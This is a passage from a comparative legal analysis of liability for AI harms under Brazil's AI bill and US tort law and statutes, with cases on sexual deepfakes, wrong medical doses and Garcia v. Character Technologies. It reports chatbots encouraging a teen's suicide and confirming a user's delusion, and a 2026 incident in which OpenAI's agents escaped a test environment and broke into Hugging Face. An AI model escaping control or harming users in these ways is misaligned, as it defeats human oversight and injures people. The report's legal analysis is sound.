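Article 35 refers consumer claims for compensation to the Consumer Defence Code, and Article 36 refers other claims to the Civil Code and special laws. For those other claims, a court deciding between strict and fault liability would have to consider the system's autonomy, its degree of risk and who the parties are.

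The most important change is in Article 37, which requires a judge to reverse the burden of proof if the victim is at a disadvantage, or if the way the system works makes proof excessively difficult. The Consumer Defence Code leaves this reversal to the judge's discretion and allows it only for consumers. Mulholland welcomes the article but criticises it for not defining how much technical difficulty is enough. She expects it to help victims who can afford experts more than those who cannot.

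Mulholland prefers an earlier draft, which a committee of jurists wrote for the Senate. It would have imposed strict liability for high-risk systems and presumed fault for all others. She thinks this would have given companies a reason to assess and document risks in advance, whereas the Senate's version leaves judges to work out the rules case by case. She also quotes the opposing view of the civil lawyers Gustavo Tepedino and Rodrigo da Guia Silva that new technical questions do not necessarily need new legal solutions.

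The jurists' draft was worse for victims outside consumer cases, however. It made suppliers of high-risk systems liable only "to the extent of their participation in the damage". Mulholland regards this rule as a better fit for layered products. But in the example above, if the fine-tuner were insolvent, the victim would collect only 50 of the 100. The Senate's version keeps the Civil Code rule, under which several wrongdoers are jointly liable and the victim can recover the full amount from a solvent one.

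The bill regulates general-purpose AI according to its capability, regardless of how its developer releases it. Articles 29 to 33 require risk assessments, documentation, summaries of the training data and cooperation with others in the chain. At a Chamber hearing on 16 September 2025, summarized by Carneiro and Fernandes in *Informação Técnica*, Jonathan Goudinho of IBM Brasil objected that these duties apply even to free, open models. He acknowledged that the bill provides for simplified rules for such models but said it leaves the details to later regulation. Another speaker, the researcher Dora Kaufman, wanted clearer definitions of "model" and "system". The distinction matters for a developer that publishes only model weights, because most of the bill's duties apply to systems.

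The Senate committee also weakened the text for generative AI. Zanatta and Rielli report that the committee deleted a duty to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights before a commercial release. The duty would have applied just before the developer of an open-weight model loses the ability to change every copy.

Among the other bills before Congress, PL 6.237/2025 concerns the institutions that would govern AI. In June 2026 a Chamber committee approved another bill, on the rights of AI consumers. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reports that the bill includes human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination.

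### For and against joint liability

Idec, a Brazilian consumer institute, wants the whole supply chain to be strictly and jointly liable, including the developers of software and algorithms. In its analysis of the bill, Idec (2024) argues that the Consumer Defence Code already imposes this liability in consumer cases and that the same rule should apply to every use of AI. It reasons partly that deployers are vulnerable too, because they know much less about the technology than developers do. Under that rule, a clinic or small shop that buys an AI tool would not bear the loss alone when the developer caused it.

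Industry objects that such rules treat very different suppliers alike. Goudinho gave the example of a company that offers a language model through an API. One customer uses it in retail and another for medical diagnosis, and only the customer controls the final risk. He thought the developer should not be exempt, but that its main task should be to give the deployer the information needed for a good assessment. He made this complaint about the impact assessment, but it applies at least as strongly to compensation, because a developer could have to pay a patient's entire loss from a use it did not choose.

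In a proposed amendment, Senator Mecias de Jesus raised the opposite objection to the shared assessment duty, arguing that it overburdens deployers, who may lack deep technical knowledge. Both objections have some force, because the developer knows more about the model and the deployer knows more about its use. They support giving developers and deployers different duties before harm occurs, but they are weaker as arguments against joint liability, which does not require the companies to have done the same thing. Joint liability only spares the victim from establishing each company's share before being paid.

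The Consumer Defence Code also limits the unfairness, because a component's maker is liable only if the component caused the damage, and the maker can claim contribution afterwards. A developer that sells access through an API can charge more for medical use, require insurance or refuse the customer. The developer of an open-weight model often has no contract with the application provider and may not know the provider exists. Industry's objection is therefore most persuasive for open weights, although the developer chose to give up that control.

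### Cases A and B, now and under the bill

In case A, the sexual image of a real woman, the user commits a crime under Brazilian law and owes her compensation. Commercial online services must keep access logs for six months, and she can ask a court to order their disclosure to identify the user.

The inference host that runs the website is the best defendant if she can reach it. She never used its service, but she can argue that Article 17 of the Code covers her as a victim of a defective service. The host would reply that the service worked as intended. She can argue that a service that digitally undresses strangers without checking their consent lacks the safety the public can expect. The host would also argue that the user alone was at fault, but the bank fraud decisions give her a good answer to that. She also has a claim under data protection law, and regulators can act without waiting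 for her, as they did over Grok.

The social platform must remove the image once she notifies it, and is liable if it does not. Before notice, it would be liable only if it had promoted the post for money, if bots had spread it, or if it systematically failed to deal with such crimes. The repository probably must act on a notice too, but only if a court regards the adapter itself as unlawful content. The fine-tuner may not be a supplier, but the Civil Code makes those who jointly commit a wrong liable for the whole loss. The base developer is the least promising defendant because its general image model probably did not make the service defective.

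The bill would not change this order much. It would require the host to add an identifier to the image and would help the woman with proof if a court decided she was not a consumer. The Senate's text bans systems intended for producing sexual abuse material of children, but has no such ban for images of adults. CGI.br recommends adding one for sexual content made without consent, and cites research in which women were more than 90 per cent of the targets of sexual deepfakes. The bill would leave rules on how content circulates online to separate legislation, so the Supreme Federal Court's ruling would continue to govern the platform.

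The patient in case B is clearly a consumer. The firm that sells the health chatbot is strictly liable for the injury and would find it very hard to prove that a dangerous dose was not a defect. A general warning would not be enough, because the firm would have to show that the patient alone was at fault.

The patient can also sue the medical fine-tuner and the base developer as makers of a component. A judge could reverse the burden of proof and require each to show that the error did not come from its work. The inference host is at greater risk of liability than under the EU directive, because Brazilian courts tend to hold everyone who helps provide a service jointly liable. If the base developer is abroad, the patient can still sue in Brazil but may have to enforce the judgment in another country. The firm therefore remains the obvious first choice to sue if it is solvent and based in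 Brazil.

Under the bill, the Consumer Defence Code would still determine who pays the patient. The chatbot would probably count as high-risk if it helps with medical procedures and poses a significant danger to health. Its makers would then have to assess its impact before selling it, and the patient's lawyers could use the assessment's published conclusions as evidence. The judge would have to reverse the burden of proof if the way the model works made it excessively hard to establish where the wrong dose came from.

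## United States: courts apply ordinary tort law layer by layer

In the United States, judges and juries largely decide how to divide liability for a harmful AI output. They apply tort law, the mostly judge-made state law under which an injured person can claim compensation from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. Tort law applies to new technology automatically, so nobody has to define a "provider" or a "deployer" before a victim can sue.

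The main argument for leaving the division to courts is that they decide after the harm, with evidence of what each company knew, tested and could have changed, while legislators have to guess at these facts in advance. For example, a firm that accidentally trains a model to recommend dangerous doses may fall far below the EU's computing threshold, but an American jury can consider whether a careful firm would have checked the doses. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends negligence as the main basis for liability because general-purpose models can cause harm in so many ways, including through stolen weights, open releases and a developer's internal use. More specialised rules miss some of these. But negligence law is uncertain, because it differs from state to state and one trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. Ramakrishnan also wants regulation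 that applies before harm occurs.

### Negligence, control and misuse

A claimant in negligence has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida explained that a duty arises under Florida law when someone's conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others and that person is in a position to control the risk. The developer of an open-weight model loses most of that control when it publishes the model, so a claim that it skipped tests before release is stronger than a claim that it failed to act afterwards.

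Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that the defendant need only have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact events, so a company cannot excuse itself by saying that its AI agent behaves unpredictably. For example, a developer that knows its model makes up medical facts can foresee a wrong dose without knowing which medicine it will involve.

Causation is harder to prove. If a developer skipped a safety test, the claimant has to show that the test would have prevented the injury, not merely that the model caused it. According to Ramakrishnan, courts often relax this requirement when the carelessness is clear. In a 1998 case, doctors had prescribed a woman twice the maximum dose of a drug. A federal appeals court held that a jury may infer causation if an act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident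 then happened.

Negligence law protects people much less against purely financial or emotional harm than against physical harm. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. Under existing negligence rules, the developer would probably owe the customer nothing. He wants courts to extend the duty of care to AI behaviour that would be a serious wrong if a person did it.

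Courts may hold a careless defendant liable for a third party's deliberate crime if the risk of that crime was one of the reasons its conduct was careless. In 2008 Florida's Supreme Court held that anyone who keeps anthrax must take care that nobody steals it and uses it to kill. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, however, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The developer of an open-weight model would have an even stronger argument that it could not have known a user's plans.

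### When a model or its weights count as a product

Product liability can apply to every company in the chain of distribution that sells or otherwise commercially distributes a defective product. American courts call this liability strict, but for design defects it often resembles negligence. Under one California test, the claimant must prove that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, and the defendant must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

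It is unsettled whether software is a product at all, as these rulings show.

| Court | Software | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Florida trial court, 2022 | Lyft's ride-hailing app | A product, where the claim concerns a defect in the app |
| California state court, October 2023 | Social media platforms | Not products, but negligence claims could proceed |
| Federal court in California, November 2023 | Social media platforms | Certain design features can support a product claim |
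| Missouri appeals court, 2025 | Lyft's ride-hailing app | A product |
| Federal court in Florida, 2025 | Character.AI's chatbot app | A product, where the claim concerns its design and not the ideas expressed in it |

Courts have long treated information differently from the object that carries it. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which are technical tools, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product. A chatbot resembles both the encyclopedia and the charts, because it provides information and also works as a technical tool.

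When a developer publishes a model's weights, liability may also depend on whether the release was commercial. Ramakrishnan thinks product liability arguably applies when a developer gives a model away for commercial advantage, but almost certainly does not apply without such a motive. Moonshot, which gives away weights and sells access to the same models, would therefore be more exposed to product liability claims than a student who releases a model with no commercial motive. Either could still be liable for negligence.

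The base developer's position also depends on the component-parts rule. A component's supplier is liable if a defect in the component caused the harm. It is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design and the integration created a defect that caused the harm. For example, if a kettle bursts because its thermostat failed, the thermostat's maker is liable. If the thermostat worked but did not suit that kettle, its maker is liable only if it substantially helped to design the thermostat into the kettle. Likewise, a developer that only publishes weights should be liable only for defects in the model itself, whereas one that helps a customer build the model into an app can also be liable if the combination is defective.

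A component's maker can also avoid liability if someone later modifies the product. In 1980 New York's highest court held that the manufacturer of a plastic-moulding machine was not liable for a design defect after the buyer cut a hole in its safety gate. In 1998 the same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn users about the danger of removing a safety guard. Some other states hold manufacturers liable for modifications they could foresee. A fine-tuner that trains away a model's refusals resembles the buyer who cut the gate, but the model's developer may know that anyone can do this cheaply.

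When several companies are liable, how much the victim recovers depends on the state. In the earlier example, the loss is 100 and the insolvent fine-tuner owes half. In a Florida negligence case, each company pays only its own share, so the victim collects 50. California keeps joint liability for economic losses, such as medical bills, but not for pain and suffering. If economic losses make up 60 of the 100, the victim can recover all 60 from the solvent companies but only half of the other 40, for a total of 80.

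### Section 230 and text that a model wrote

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It is the main reason Americans can rarely sue a social network over a user's post. Courts have applied it even when the platform ignored a complaint, which could make the platform liable in China, the EU or Brazil.

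The protection does not cover content that the service helped to create, and the statute treats anyone responsible for creating information "in whole or in part" as its provider. A chatbot's operator seems to fit that description, because its system composes the answer. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text would fall outside the protection, but the court did not decide the question.

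A company can reply that the model reworks what other people wrote and responds to what the user asked. The statute also expressly covers providers of software that can "digest" or "translate" content. This argument is fairly strong for a faithful summary of a news article but very weak for a dose that appears in no source.

An application provider could claim that the words came from another company's model, while the base model's developer could blame the application provider's instructions. If courts accepted both arguments, the victim would have nobody to sue. The phrase "in part" should prevent that, because it allows both companies to be responsible for the same answer.

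Claimants can also avoid Section 230 by suing over the product's design. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a high-speed car crash. The claim concerned Snap's own design rather than anything a user had published.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's suit, filed in October 2024, produced the most important American ruling so far on liability across the layers of an AI product. In April 2023 her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, downloaded Character.AI, an app in which chatbots play characters. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, often in romantic or sexual terms, and also to one presented as a licensed therapist. He became withdrawn and quit his basketball team. A human therapist, who did not know about the app, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social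 media.

His parents took away his phone in February 2024. Five days later he found it and told one of the characters that he could come home to her right away. The chatbot encouraged him, and he took his own life moments later.

Garcia sued Character Technologies, which ran the app; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google. According to her complaint, the founders developed the language model LaMDA at Google. Google refused to release it to the public in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, but encouraged them to keep working on the technology. They left that November to start Character Technologies. In May 2023, Google agreed to supply the company with cloud computing in exchange for a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024, after Sewell's death, Google licensed the company's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both founders.

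On 21 May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all the claims proceed. At this early stage the judge had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true. Garcia alleged that the model originated at Google, that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing. If so, Google could be liable as a component maker that had taken a substantial part in integrating its component. The alleged defect was the model's humanlike manner, which led Sewell to read too much into its words.

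The judge said Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made publicly available. She relied on an earlier case in which generic drug makers had copied a brand-name company's label. The passage helps open-weight developers less than it first appears to, because downloading a file of weights and running that same file inside a product differs from copying published ideas.

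Google also faced a claim for aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial assistance. Knowledge was plausible because Google's employees had researched the dangers of such models. On assistance, the Supreme Court had decided in 2023 that Twitter did not aid terrorists by offering them the same service as everyone else. The judge distinguished that case because Google had allegedly tailored its computing to Character Technologies' needs. An inference host that sells a standard service to any customer would therefore be safer than one that builds a custom system.

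The defendants mainly argued that the chatbot's output was speech, which users had a constitutional right to receive. The judge was "not prepared" to hold that it was speech at that stage. She accepted the product claims where they concerned design choices, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms. She also found that the defendants had been able to control the risk they created by releasing the app.

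The case never reached trial. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that Garcia had agreed to settle with all the defendants, according to a filing of 7 January 2026, and that four other cases settled too. The court documents did not include the terms. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

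Because of the settlement, no jury tested the allegations and no higher court reviewed the judge's reasoning. Google had denied making any part of the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The order does not decide whether chatbot output is speech, or how Google and Character Technologies would have divided the damages. It is also a poor guide to how courts would treat ordinary suppliers, because few base developers have employed their customer's founders, supplied its computing and then rehired them.

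### Lawsuits since Garcia

The Character.AI cases in Colorado, New York and Texas resembled Garcia's and ended in the same round of settlements. In another case, a man killed his mother after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his delusion that she was plotting against him. Her estate sued both OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft in California in December 2025. It alleges that Microsoft approved the model's release knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short. That would make Microsoft answerable for its own decision, not merely for investing in OpenAI.

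A supplier can also be sued without its customer. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday, whose software screened candidates for many employers. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, which could make it directly liable for discrimination.

Most of the other chatbot suits concern OpenAI, which trains the model, runs it and sells the product. In June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued five OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman, on claims including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that at least eight states had sued OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT by mid-November. These cases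 may settle what a careful developer must do, but they will do little to clarify how to divide the loss between separate companies.

California's suit of 16 November 2026 is different because no customer was involved. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts model weights. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) says that, according to the complaint, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. California also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but had disclosed only 27 publicly. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

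California relies on public nuisance, which protects rights shared by the community, and on its Unfair Competition Law. Product liability would fit poorly because OpenAI had not sold or distributed the models it was testing. The state is seeking court orders, the surrender of profits, and a $2,500 penalty from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

If California wins, a developer could be answerable for dangerous testing even if it never releases the model. The same reasoning could apply to an open-weight developer, which controls its own tests as fully as OpenAI does. California's claim that OpenAI misled the public about safety could also be a template for suits against developers that publish weights with false assurances. But the case is still at an early stage, and the state would have to connect a later injury to the developer's own conduct.

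### Developers that only publish weights

None of these cases decides whether a developer that only published weights is liable for harm. Google supplied computing as well as technology, and OpenAI ran its own models. In a partly similar copyright case, a federal judge in California let artists pursue Stability AI in August 2024 on the theory that it had induced others to infringe their copyright by distributing its image model, Stable Diffusion. The artists also sued DeviantArt, which had built a product on the model. But Stability AI also ran its own paid service, and the ruling concerned only whether the claims could proceed.

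Supporters of liability think developers who give models away should owe the ordinary duty of care. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, compares an exemption for them to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that protected charities from suits by people they had injured. He argues that good intentions and public benefits do not excuse carelessness. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer does not test its model adequately, and as a result the model encourages a teenager who downloaded it to self-harm. Ramakrishnan thinks the developer could be liable in negligence even without a commercial motive, unless a court made an exception on policy grounds.

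AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* criticises proposals to hold frontier developers liable when others misuse or modify their models, arguing that this would discourage open releases. R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* recommends liability shields that vary with the level of risk. A developer could also argue that it no longer controls the risk after publishing a model, since Florida's test for a duty of care seems to require such control.

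A court could reconcile these positions by holding the developer to reasonable care before publication, while the developer still controls the model, without making it responsible for everything a fine-tuner adds later. Negligence law also lets a court weigh the public benefits of openness when it decides what care was reasonable, so a complete exemption seems unnecessary. Victims would still struggle to prove causation, because someone who runs a model at home may leave no record of its use.

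### Cases A and B under US tort law

In case A, the sexual image of a real woman, her clearest claim is against the user, for invading her privacy and intentionally causing her distress. The most useful defendant is the inference host that runs the website. The host would invoke Section 230 because the user supplied the photographs and the request, but that defence looks weak because the host's own system made the image.

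Her injury is not physical, so ordinary negligence and product liability may give her nothing. She would probably have to rely on privacy claims or show that the host behaved outrageously. That is easier against a website built to make sexual images of real people than against a general image service. Public authorities can also sue. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such websites under the Unfair Competition Law, which California later used against OpenAI.

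Section 230 probably protects the social platform from her claim for compensation, even if it ignored her complaint, although a separate federal statute requires it to remove the image. Section 230 probably also protects the weight repository, because someone else supplied the adapter. The fine-tuner made a tool for this purpose, which looks like substantial assistance. But she would have to prove that the fine-tuner actually knew of the wrong, and a general awareness that people might misuse the adapter may not be enough. Her claim against the base developer is again the weakest.

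The patient in case B suffered a physical injury and can bring a negligence claim against the firm that sells the health chatbot. The firm offered dosage advice to the public, so it could foresee this injury, and it could have tested the answers or blocked specific doses. A product liability claim is less certain. The firm would compare its chatbot to the mushroom encyclopedia and argue that the patient is complaining about information. The patient would reply that the firm sold a tool for working out doses, and that its design was defective because, for example, it didn't check doses against a list of safe maximums.

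The medical fine-tuner is liable as a component supplier if its training introduced the wrong dose and the model counts as a product. It is also liable in negligence if it failed to test for such errors. If the original model already gave that dose, the patient could sue the base developer on the same grounds, though a foreign developer might contest the court's jurisdiction. The inference host ran a standard service, so it would probably not be liable unless it caused the error.

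American procedure helps the patient find out which company was at fault. Before trial, the patient can demand documents from the defendants. The patient can also subpoena companies in the United States that are not part of the case, which the EU's directive does not provide for. If it is still unclear who was at fault, the patient might rely on a 1948 California case in which two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man. He could not tell whose shot had hit him, so the court made each hunter prove that it was not his. The patient would first have to show that each company had been careless, which the injured consumer in Brazil does not have to do.

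## United States: statutes and bills on developers, hosts and open weights

American legislators have begun to supplement tort law with specific duties. The statutes passed so far address particular problems, such as sexual deepfakes, and none contains a general rule for dividing a loss among the companies behind an AI product. The bills before Congress focus on the developers of the most advanced models. The important question for open weights is whether those developers would also answer for what others do with a model after its release.

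| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Layer addressed | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force or enacted** | | | |
| Take It Down Act (federal) | In force; removal duty since 19 May 2026 | Platforms, and anyone who publishes the image | No separate rule; covers images, not model files |
| SB 53, frontier transparency (California) | In force since 1 January 2026 | Base developers of very large models | Same duties as for closed models |
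| AI Transparency Act (California) | Enacted 2024; the 2025 amendment phases it in from 2 August 2026 | Application providers, licensors, repositories, platforms | Covers sites that offer weights, from 1 January 2027 |
| AB 621, deepfake pornography (California) | In force since 1 January 2026 | Website operators and their suppliers | No separate rule |
| AB 316, autonomy defence (California) | In force since 1 January 2026 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Same rule for all |
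| Federal testing guidelines | Voluntary, August 2026 | Base developers of the most capable closed models | American open-weight models exempt |
| **Proposed** | | | |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House, July 2026 | Large base developers | Selects developers by size |
| Senate duty of care | Under negotiation since September 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models | Undecided |
| CLAIM Act | Draft, October 2026 | Developers of AI agents | Depends on the final text |
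| Senators' call for civil and criminal liability | Political demand | Makers and users of advanced models | Undecided |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, 2 December 2026 | Frontier developers | Not mentioned when the sponsors announced their outline |
| **Failed** | | | |
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed, September 2024 | Base developers of very large models | Developer responsible for most fine-tuned copies |

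### Sexual images: the platform and the website's suppliers

The Take It Down Act, a federal law of May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or generated. A generated image counts only if a reasonable viewer could not tell it from an authentic one. Platforms that mainly carry users' content must let people report such images, remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. The act gives victims no right to sue the platform, so Section 230 still usually prevents them from claiming compensation from it.

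California's AB 621 targets businesses that keep sexual deepfake websites running. A victim can sue anyone who knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids the making or spreading of sexual deepfakes, and can recover up to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice. The law presumes that a company is helping if it provides computing or payment services to a website whose main purpose is making sexual deepfakes, receives evidence of this, and does not cut the website off within 30 days.

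This is a sensible way to deal with anonymous operators, because their suppliers are easier to find and the website cannot run without them. It works less well against a source of open weights, because once the operator has downloaded a model and an adapter, the repository cannot stop it by withdrawing access.

### Safety reports from the largest developers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Before or when it releases such a model, a developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. It must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. A developer whose group has more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework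 for managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

The act has no open-source exemption. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, as a release of weights does. But many open-weight models are too small to be covered. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier EU example took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, roughly 6 per cent of California's threshold. Computation used in the original training and in any later modification counts towards the threshold, so it is unclear whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model becomes a frontier developer itself.

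Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, but none of that money compensates victims. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which follows state bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest proposals failed while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. That makes the laws easier to comply with, but they may change little for companies that are already careful.

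### Marking duties for licensors and model-hosting sites

California's AI Transparency Act requires hidden marks in generated images, video and audio, but not in text. It applies to providers of generative AI systems with more than one million monthly users. These providers must also offer a free tool for detecting their systems' output.

Under the act, a provider that licenses its system to another company must require that company, by contract, to keep the marking function. If the provider learns that a licensee has disabled the function, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. These rules make sense between companies that have a contract and know each other, but they fit open weights badly, because a permissive licence such as the MIT licence doesn't require anyone to keep the marking function. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, points out that an open-source developer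 also generally cannot withdraw its permission later.

From 1 January 2027, the 2025 amendment bars sites that offer source code or model weights for download in California from knowingly offering a generative AI system that lacks the marks the act requires. Neither China's labelling rules nor the EU's AI Act contains an equivalent duty for repositories. The California duty's reach is uncertain because the marking requirement applies only to providers with more than a million users. A repository could argue that it may keep offering a hobbyist's model because that model doesn't have to mark anything. Large social platforms must let users see whatever information a file carries about its origin.

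### No defence that the AI acted on its own

In California civil cases, AB 316 bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers the base developer, the fine-tuner and the application provider.

The statute bars all of these companies from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it doesn't make any of them strictly liable. A defendant can still bring evidence that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another company was partly at fault. A base developer could therefore still blame a fine-tuner, and the fine-tuner could blame the application provider.

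### How open-source developers changed a California law

Open-source developers have had some success in Sacramento, though their clearest recent win concerned children's ages rather than AI models. California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age at account setup and pass an age range on to apps. Apple or Microsoft can do this fairly easily, but volunteers who maintain a version of Linux, the free operating system, may not run user accounts at all. The act also seemed to cover people who had only contributed code to a larger product.

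Open-source organisations, developers and users warned that small projects might have to stop offering their software in the state. As Slater recounts, legislators responded by clarifying that the duties apply to complete operating systems and consumer apps, not to the components inside them. They also excluded anyone who distributes an operating system or app under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. Colorado took a similar approach.

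Slater argues that duties should depend on what each party knows and controls, not that open projects should be exempt from regulation. The age law is a fairly easy case for that principle, since Apple and Microsoft can still supply the age signal on most devices. With a dangerous model, there may be no company that can fill a similar role, for instance when someone runs the weights at home. Slater's principle therefore supports exempting open projects from monitoring users, but not from testing a model before release.

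### SB 1047 and responsibility for later versions

California's SB 1047 of 2024 is a precedent for making a developer answer for fine-tuned copies of its model. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to take reasonable care against mass casualties and comparable disasters. This duty also covered a model's "derivatives", which included fine-tuned copies unless the fine-tuner used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

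That limit was extremely high. The medical fine-tuning in the EU example took about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly one seven-millionth of the limit, and stripping out a model's safeguards can take similarly little computation. The original developer would therefore have had to consider almost every modification that anyone could afford. But the bill covered only disasters, so it would not have applied to a fabricated sexual image or one patient's wrong dose. It also required the developer to be able to shut the model down, but only the copies it still controlled.

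*California's AI Bill Threatens To Derail Open-Source Innovation*, published by Reason, warned that developers would keep their models closed if they were liable for harmful modifications and misuse. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, argued that the bill should go further and make developers liable even where nobody could prove that a dangerous capability was foreseeable, because the laboratories understand the risks best and should have to ensure their systems are safe. This reasoning, like the component-parts rule in tort law, applies better to a defect in the original model than to a capability that a fine-tuner adds.

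Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it selected models by their size and cost rather than by the risk of their uses. SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept a computing threshold but dropped the duty of care and the responsibility for derivatives.

### The federal bills after the agent break-ins

The break-ins by AI companies' own agents in 2026 revived the idea of binding duties, this time in Congress. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported on 11 September that Senate negotiators were debating a law that would make technology companies responsible for designing safe AI products. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was leading the talks with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators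 wanted to require companies to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Under the proposal, the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. By mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

The negotiators call this a "duty of care", but it is a regulatory duty, unlike the one in a negligence case. The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Nothing in the reported terms would entitle an injured person to compensation. The effect on open weights would depend on how the law defines the most advanced models. A fixed capability threshold would eventually cover open-weight models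 that lag behind the leading ones, while a threshold that rises as the leading models improve would continue to exclude them.

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act deals with compensation instead. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), it would make it easier for third parties to sue a developer whose agents harm them. A company whose systems are damaged by an agent often has no contract with the developer, and it may struggle to recover a purely financial loss by suing for negligence. For an agent built on open weights, the bill's effect would depend largely on whether "developer" means the company that trained the model or the one that turned it into an agent.

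Several senators from both parties want to go further and hold the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable when the models are misused. They argue that this would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Including users makes the proposal fairer to developers of open weights, since the user is sometimes the only person who knew how the model would be used.

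The newest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. They released an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft, listed by Targeted News Service, on 2 December. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo outside checks on their work. It would also add civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Like the EU's power to withdraw a model, this would do little about weights that people have already downloaded.

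If the SAFE AI Act also made developers answer for versions that others fine-tune, it would face the same objection as SB 1047. The sponsors did not mention fine-tuning or open weights when they announced the outline, and they were still asking for comments on the text. A workable rule would have to specify which modifications a developer should anticipate, such as the removal of safeguards.

An older Senate bill, the RISE Act of 2025, would protect a developer from certain lawsuits over professionals' use of its product if it published details of the product's training data, tests and known failures. The developer would lose this protection if it acted recklessly or failed to update the documents within 30 days of finding a new flaw, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. A doctor who relied on the product would remain liable to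 the patient.

### Supporters of binding duties and the open-weight letter

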